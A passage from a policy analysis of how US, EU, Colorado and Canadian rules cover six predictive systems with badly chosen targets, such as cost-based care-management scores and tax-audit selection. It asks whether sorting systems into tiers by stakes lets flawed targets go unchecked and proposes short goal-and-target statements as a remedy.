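The IRS must follow the memo, but it is unclear whether audit selection is high-impact. Selecting a return does not establish that anyone owes money. However, the Dependent Database selects returns automatically, and a delayed refund is a significant effect on a low-income family. The database also combines risk scores with rules, which complicates its classification because software that only follows human-written rules does not count as AI under the memo.

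An impact assessment must describe the system's intended purpose, its expected benefit, and the quality and appropriateness of its data. This comes close to comparing the goal with the target, but the agency defines the purpose. If IRS officials named finding overclaimed credits as the purpose, the assessment would expose the problem only if somebody asked why they had chosen that over finding the most unpaid tax.

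### Colorado

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions. The law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to complete regular impact assessments covering a system's purpose, data and outputs. The legislature delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

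The new law covers automated systems that materially influence "consequential" decisions in fields such as employment, housing, insurance, health care and essential government services. Organisations must tell people when they use such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain it and let them correct wrong data and ask for human review. Developers must tell their customers about intended uses and known limitations. The law drops the earlier duty to prevent discrimination and the requirement for impact assessments.

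These rights help when a record is wrong, but the records in most of the six cases are accurate. A Black patient with a low care-management score could check every medical bill and find no mistake, because the hospital did spend less on their care. A human reviewer who trusted the score would reach the same answer. The 2024 law did not require anyone to test the target either, but an impact assessment would at least have described the system's purpose alongside its output.

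A patient whom a cost-based score never selects may not know there was a decision to challenge. The law works better for people who apply for something and are refused than for people whom a system passes over without telling them, such as women who were never shown an ad for a job.

### Canada's scored assessment

Before a Canadian federal department automates all or part of an administrative decision, its staff must complete an online questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Their answers about the project, the decision and the data produce an impact score. Answers about safeguards can reduce the score.

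| Impact score | Level | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25% | I | The system |
| 26 to 50% | II | The system |
| 51 to 75% | III | A person |
| 76 to 100% | IV | A person |

If a department earns at least 80 percent of the points for safeguards, the system's impact score falls by 15 percent. That reduction would move a system with a score of 55 percent from level III to level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision.

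The questionnaire has a direct question about whether the stakes are very high. Others cover how long the effects last, whether they can be reversed, and whether the people concerned are vulnerable. Staff also have to describe the system's output and how to interpret it. These written answers earn no points, so a department that predicts the wrong thing can get the same score as one that predicts the right thing. But departments must publish their completed assessments, which gives outsiders a chance to notice such a mistake.

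The requirement applies only to the federal government, so only one of the six cases, tax audits, has a Canadian equivalent that it covers. Even then, choosing a return for audit may be only a step towards an administrative decision.

### The six cases and the rules

The first table shows which rules reach which cases. For overbooking, the only "covered" entry disappears on 28 December 2026.

| Rule | Care management | Missed appointments | Length of stay | Housing score | Tax audits | Job ads |
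|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Health nondiscrimination rule (92.210) | Covered | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Health-record disclosures (until 28 December 2026) | Arguable | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Medicare Advantage coverage rules | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
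| EU high-risk category (duties from December 2027) | Arguable | Not covered | Arguable | Covered | Arguable | Covered |
| US "high-impact" category | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Arguable | Not covered | Arguable | Arguable | Not covered | Arguable |
| Canada's impact assessment | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered |

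The second table gives the reason for each arguable entry.

| Rule | Case | Why it is arguable |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | Length of stay | The exemption is for health care facilities, but an insurer's tool may have no medical purpose |
| Health nondiscrimination rule | Length of stay | UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage, and slow recovery is not a protected characteristic |
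| Health-record disclosures | Care management | Only scores supplied by a developer of certified software count |
| EU high-risk category | Care management | A public health service is within the rule; a private hospital may not be |
| EU high-risk category | Length of stay | The provider may describe the tool as a planning aid |
| EU high-risk category | Tax audits | Looking for overclaimed credits resembles judging eligibility for a benefit |
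| US "high-impact" category | Tax audits | An audit delays a refund but is not a finding that tax is due |
| Colorado | Care management | The score affects access to extra care, but patients keep their ordinary care |
| Colorado | Length of stay | Federal Medicare law overrides many state rules for these insurers |
| Colorado | Housing score | Housing is on the list, but the duties may not extend to a county government |
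| Colorado | Job ads | Showing an ad affects who hears of a job, not who gets it |
| Canada's impact assessment | Tax audits | Selection may be only a step towards an administrative decision |

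## Whether sorting systems by stakes misses badly chosen targets

Most of these rules sort systems by stakes, giving more scrutiny to those whose intended use appears more serious. This lets regulators concentrate on systems that could plainly ruin someone's life. But a badly chosen target can also do harm in a system that looks routine, where nobody may be checking the target.

### The claim

Stakes-based tiering underweights the risk of bad targets if systems in low tiers cause more harm through them than their tier implies. The expected harm from a system's target is roughly

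chance that the target is bad × people affected × average harm to each

Regulators mostly sort systems into tiers by the last factor, how badly a decision could hurt one person. The table compares two invented systems, with harm in arbitrary units.

| System | Chance of a bad target | People affected | Harm to each | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole score (high tier) | 20% | 2,000 | 100 | 40,000 |
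| Patient outreach list (low tier) | 20% | 1,000,000 | 1 | 200,000 |

The outreach list does five times as much expected harm because it affects so many more people. Not everyone accepts adding up harms like this, and someone could reasonably hold that no number of short delays is as bad as one wrongful year in prison. On that view, the claim has to rest on low-tier systems that hurt individuals badly, such as a score that keeps a very sick patient from getting a nurse.

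A few examples can show that tiering sometimes misjudges a system. Showing that it generally does would require counting how often targets are badly chosen in each tier, and no such count seems to exist.

### Why low tiers could hide bad targets

Regulators assign a tier based on a system's intended use, usually before anyone has examined its target. But the target affects how much harm that use can do. Software for "population health management" sounds administrative, and it may be little more than that if it ranks patients correctly. If it ranks them by cost, some of the sickest patients go without help.

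Organisations also often classify their own systems. Canadian departments fill in their own questionnaires, and US agencies decide whether their systems are high-impact. An organisation that has mistaken cost for need will probably see its score as a harmless way to find needy patients, so the same mistake can produce both the bad target and the low rating. The low rating can then lead to lower design standards, as with the maths tutoring platform.

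Finally, a bad target may never cause an incident that anyone could report. Suppose a score wrongly leaves 10,000 patients out of a care programme, which raises each patient's chance of a hospital stay from 20 to 22 percent. About 2,200 of them will go into hospital instead of 2,000. No patient or doctor can tell which 200 stays the programme would have prevented, so nobody has grounds to report any of them. Someone can detect the harm only by comparing groups of patients.

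### Twelve reports in seven and a half years

US medical device law provides a way to test this last point. When Congress excluded administrative software from the definition of a device, it also required a report every two years on the health risks and benefits of the excluded software. The FDA compiles the reports from adverse event reports, published research, interviews and public comments.

The series began with FDA's *Report on Non-Device Software Functions* (2018). The table lists the adverse events in each edition's section on administrative software.

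| Edition | Period covered | Adverse events | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | December 2016 to July 2018 | 3 | Two electronic prescribing errors; orders for tests and treatments that never arrived |
| 2020 | July 2018 to July 2020 | 5 | Three prescribing errors; a wrong doctor on patient lists; a wrong start time for orders |
| 2022 | July 2020 to July 2022 | 3 | Three errors in laboratory software |
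| 2024 | July 2022 to July 2024 | 1 | A scan request that did not reach the scheduling queue |

None of the twelve events involved a prediction target, and the administrative sections of the last three editions do not mention biased targets anywhere else. FDA had not published a 2026 edition by the start of December. In July it asked for public comments to help prepare one, according to its *Reports on Non-Device Software Functions*.

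Twelve events cannot be close to a full count of the problems with software that most American hospitals use. Nobody has to report these problems, and FDA warns in several editions that it may be missing some. The agency defines harm to patient safety as a risk that leads to a serious event, such as a death or a hospital stay. FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) also excludes reports with incomplete information about the malfunction. A score with a bad target doesn't malfunction, because it predicts what its developers built it to predict.

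The 2019 study of care-management scores allows a more direct test. It appeared during the period the 2020 edition covers and concerned software for managing patient populations, a category explicitly listed in the exclusion. FDA included published research regardless of quality, but did not list this study among its sources. The agency may have considered it out of scope, but it still missed a prominent example of this kind of harm.

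In that edition, FDA did cite an average benefit, from a study in which automatic rescheduling software shortened the wait for a primary care visit by 15 days. No individual patient would have reported that benefit, and FDA learned of it only because researchers had measured it. FDA could learn of a small average harm the same way, but only if someone studied it and the agency found the study.

The administrative section of FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2022) leaves out the overbooking study, published the year before, but describes research that used prescription and insurance records to model patients' costs. Patients who filled all their initial prescriptions had lower costs and were less likely to go into hospital. The researchers suggested that care programmes could use this information to choose patients and achieve the greatest savings.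 FDA summarised the finding as a positive effect on health care costs and listed it among the benefits to health, which comes close to treating cost as a measure of health.

The 2024 edition comes closest to addressing the problem of badly chosen targets. It describes a study of 669 eye patients that compared diagnosis codes in billing and electronic records with a review of the patients' medical records. The codes identified cataracts and glaucoma accurately but blindness and low vision poorly. A model trained to predict the codes could therefore miss many patients with the greatest loss of sight, though the FDA does not draw this conclusion.

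These reports are fairly good evidence that a regulator who relied on reported incidents would not find out if bad targets were harming many patients, though they are not evidence that this harm is happening.

### What hospitals check

Many hospitals now use predictive models for routine work. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey for the federal health IT office. In 2024, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive models that worked with their electronic records, up from 66 percent in 2023. The table covers only the hospitals that used such models.

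| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Used models for scheduling | 51% | 67% |
| Used models for billing | 36% | 61% |
| Checked any models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Checked all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Checked any models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Checked all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Scheduling and billing were the fastest-growing uses, while the use of models to recommend treatments rose by only two percentage points. Chang and colleagues suggest that hospitals may hold back from using models to recommend treatments because errors are riskier. If so, hospitals are informally sorting uses by risk and expanding fastest in those they consider least risky.

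Paige Nong and colleagues' study of the 2023 survey gives lower figures for these checks. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that 61 percent of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and only 44 percent for bias. These figures closely match the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models. Some of the other 56 percent also checked for bias, since nearly three-quarters of hospitals had checked at least some models for it.

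In the survey, hospitals reported what share of all their models they had checked, without separating the models by use. A hospital that checked "most" could have tested every model that predicts sepsis and none that schedules appointments. The results therefore cannot show whether hospitals check routine systems less carefully, and the claim about tiering depends on that.

The questionnaire also had no question about whether hospitals' targets matched their goals. Its example of an accuracy check was sensitivity or specificity, and its example of a bias check was whether false positives were equally common among patients of different races. Analysts normally run both checks against the target, so a cost-prediction score could pass them even if it ranked sick patients too low.

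In 2024, 62 percent of hospitals in multi-hospital systems checked all or most of their models for bias, compared with 31 percent of independent hospitals. One person answered the survey for each hospital, and about a fifth of these respondents did not know whether anyone had checked. Only about half of the hospitals responded, so the true rates could be lower if hospitals with better oversight were more likely to take part.

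According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested that hospitals might skip an evaluation for reasons including cost, a lack of technical skill, underestimating the possible harm, and a belief that nobody requires it. These reasons did not come from survey answers. Placing a system in a low tier could encourage the last two.

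Routine uses have probably kept growing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 53 percent of all hospitals used AI for scheduling in 2025, and the same share used it for billing. The 2024 figures convert to about 48 percent of all hospitals for scheduling and 43 percent for billing. The comparison is rough because the newer survey also counted tools that were not connected to the electronic record.

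### Objections drawn from the six cases

Several of the six systems count as high-stakes when the decision is considered along with the software. An insurer's decision to end nursing-home coverage is serious by any standard, and so is a county's decision about how to allocate housing. Only overbooking is clearly outside the EU's high-risk category. A defender of tiering could fairly conclude that regulators should improve the tiers rather than abandon them.

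Overbooking is not a good example of a hidden bad target either, because most of the harm comes from the timetable. Of the six cases, care management under US device law is the clearest example of a low tier hiding a bad target. One clear example supports the claim that tiering can miss bad targets, but it is weak evidence for any broader claim.

Customers can change how they use a product after a regulator has classified it, so better tiers would solve only part of the problem. The hospital in the 2019 study chose its own cutoffs for the care programme. If the allegations about nH Predict are true, insurers turned a planning forecast into a limit on care, a change that a classification based on the developer's description would have missed.

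The six cases also cannot show how common bad targets are, because researchers or lawyers found, or alleged, a problem in each one. Hospitals, insurers and agencies may run thousands of routine models with adequate targets. There is no good reply to this objection at present. Outsiders also study the systems for which they can get data, which could make bad targets look either more or less common than they are.

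Some high-tier systems also have badly chosen targets, including the rearrest scores used in courts and the triage index used in emergency departments. This need not refute the claim about tiering, which requires only that low-tier systems do more harm than their tier implies. But it weakens the case for moving systems to a higher tier, which will achieve little if the reviewers there test a system's accuracy and never compare its target with the goal.

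### The cost of reviewing everything

Tiering exists because a regulator or hospital cannot examine every system in depth. Let p be the chance that a target is bad, q the chance that a review leads to a repair, H the harm that the repair would prevent, and c the cost of the review. The review is worth doing if

p × q × H > c

Suppose one target in twenty is bad, and a full review costs $20,000 and leads to a repair half the time when the target is bad. The review pays for itself only if the repair would prevent more than $800,000 worth of harm. Many appointment systems at small clinics would not meet that threshold. If a one-page description of the target costs $200 and leads to a repair one time in five when the target is bad, the repair has to prevent only more than $20,000 worth of harm.

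These figures are invented, but they show why the cost objection is much stronger against full reviews than against a cheap first check. Developers could also spread the cost. In 2024, 80 percent of the hospitals that used predictive models got at least some of them from their electronic records supplier. If a supplier described its no-show model once, all its customers could use that description. Each hospital would still have to consider its own decision rule, because two hospitals can use the same score differently.

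### Rejecting a whole class of systems

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) take a more sweeping approach than tiering. They examine the use of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and to make decisions about them on that basis. They describe seven recurring flaws in such systems, including that the target often differs from what decision-makers care about and that good predictions do not necessarily lead to good decisions. Others include the limits on how well anyone can predict people's lives and the difficulty of contesting a decision.

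They applied these criticisms to eight consequential systems and concluded that developers should have to show that such a system is legitimate before anyone uses it. The advantage of this approach is that people can question a bad target before it causes a visible disaster. But their examples involve serious decisions, so it is less clear how far the argument extends to systems that schedule clinic appointments.

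The case for a presumption against prediction also depends on what would replace it. In the overbooking simulations, changing the scheduling objective was almost as fair as giving up individual predictions and much less costly. Allegheny County's old questionnaire was no better than its first housing model at identifying people who would stay homeless, and the county did better by changing the model's target.

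### Data bias profiles

A cheaper idea is to attach a standard set of measurements to every data set. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes a "data bias profile" with three of them:

- the difference between the two groups' shares of the data
- how much better a model separates positive from negative cases in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one
- how well the inputs predict which group a person belongs to

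The second measurement, which is meant to detect biased labels, averages two differences in AUC. The first is between the model's AUC in one group and its AUC in the other. The second is between how often the model ranks an advantaged person with a positive label above a disadvantaged person with a negative one, and how often it ranks a disadvantaged person with a positive label above an advantaged person with a negative one.

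The case for measuring labels is strong. The researchers added known biases to seven data sets, including one of chest X-rays. A model trained on the original X-ray data detected disease in men and women at rates 1 percentage point apart. When the researchers removed every woman from the training data, the difference rose to 6 points. When they instead relabelled a fifth of the women's positive cases as negative, it rose to 9 points, and when they relabelled all of them, it reached 48. A rule that requires representative data but ignores labels could therefore miss the more damaging fault.

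Analysts can calculate the profile without outside data, which would make it practical for low-tier systems but also limits what it can detect. A score that predicts cost equally well for Black and White patients would probably show no problem on the second measurement, because the calculation includes no data on how ill patients are. The profile would also miss a fault that affects every group, such as the housing score's failure to identify people who would stay homeless.

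Even in the researchers' own tests, corrupting the labels in one data set, about criminal defendants, barely changed the measurement. The researchers describe the profile as an early prototype and don't say how much bias is too much. It could usefully supplement a description of the target, but it cannot replace one.

### A short statement for every system

The simplest alternative is to require a short statement of the goal and target for every system, whatever its tier. The table shows what such a statement might contain for the care-management score in the 2019 study.

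| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find the patients with the greatest health needs |
| Target | Medical spending in the following year |
| Decision | Patients above the 97th percentile qualify for extra care |
| Why the target and goal might differ | People who have trouble getting care cost less than equally ill people |
| Independent check | At the cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8 |

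Before the study, the last entry would presumably have been "none", and a hospital would have known from that what to ask for. Writing the statement requires no special data, and a buyer could read it in a minute. The model cards for US health-record software contain some of the same information, but it is spread across 31 items.

A developer can still write a misleading statement, most easily by redefining the goal to match the target, as a tax agency would if it stated its goal as finding overclaimed credits. The organisation that makes the decision should therefore write the entry for the goal, and publishing the statement would let outsiders challenge it. Some organisations would fill in the form and change nothing, but even a careless statement would give a regulator or journalist a starting point for investigating.

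### Tiers based on reach and loss

Regulators could reserve independent checks, the more expensive step, for systems that cover many people or can withhold something important. These criteria depend less on how a developer describes its product. The table applies them to the six cases.

| System | Reach | The most a person could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Care management | About 200 million people a year, across all such tools | Help with a serious illness |
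| Missed appointments | Patients of more than 142 organisations, for one model | Time, and possibly the visit |
| Length of stay | Nursing-home patients of two large insurers | Weeks of care |
| Housing score | More than 2,000 households a year in one county | A home |
| Tax audits | About 148 million returns a year | A refund, at least until the audit ends |
| Job ads | Everyone in an advertiser's chosen audience | The chance to hear about a job |

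A system should qualify if it meets either criterion. If regulators multiplied the two, the housing score might rank low because it covers only one county, even though the people it fails can stay homeless. Overbooking would qualify on reach alone, and the check could be as simple as comparing how long different groups wait.

These tiers are still based on stakes, and someone still has to judge what counts as a serious loss, but they now include what a person may fail to receive without ever knowing about it. All six cases would probably qualify, but that is a weak test of the criteria because the cases were already suspected of causing harm. If most harmless systems also qualified, the tiers would save little work.

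Regulators could find out whether sorting by stakes misses badly chosen targets by also checking a random sample of the systems that do not qualify as high-stakes, much as the IRS audits some tax returns at random. If 30 randomly chosen systems all had sound targets, the true rate of bad targets in that tier would probably be below 10 percent. Comparing tiers would require larger samples. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 20 percent, a regulator would need to check about 200 systems in each tier.
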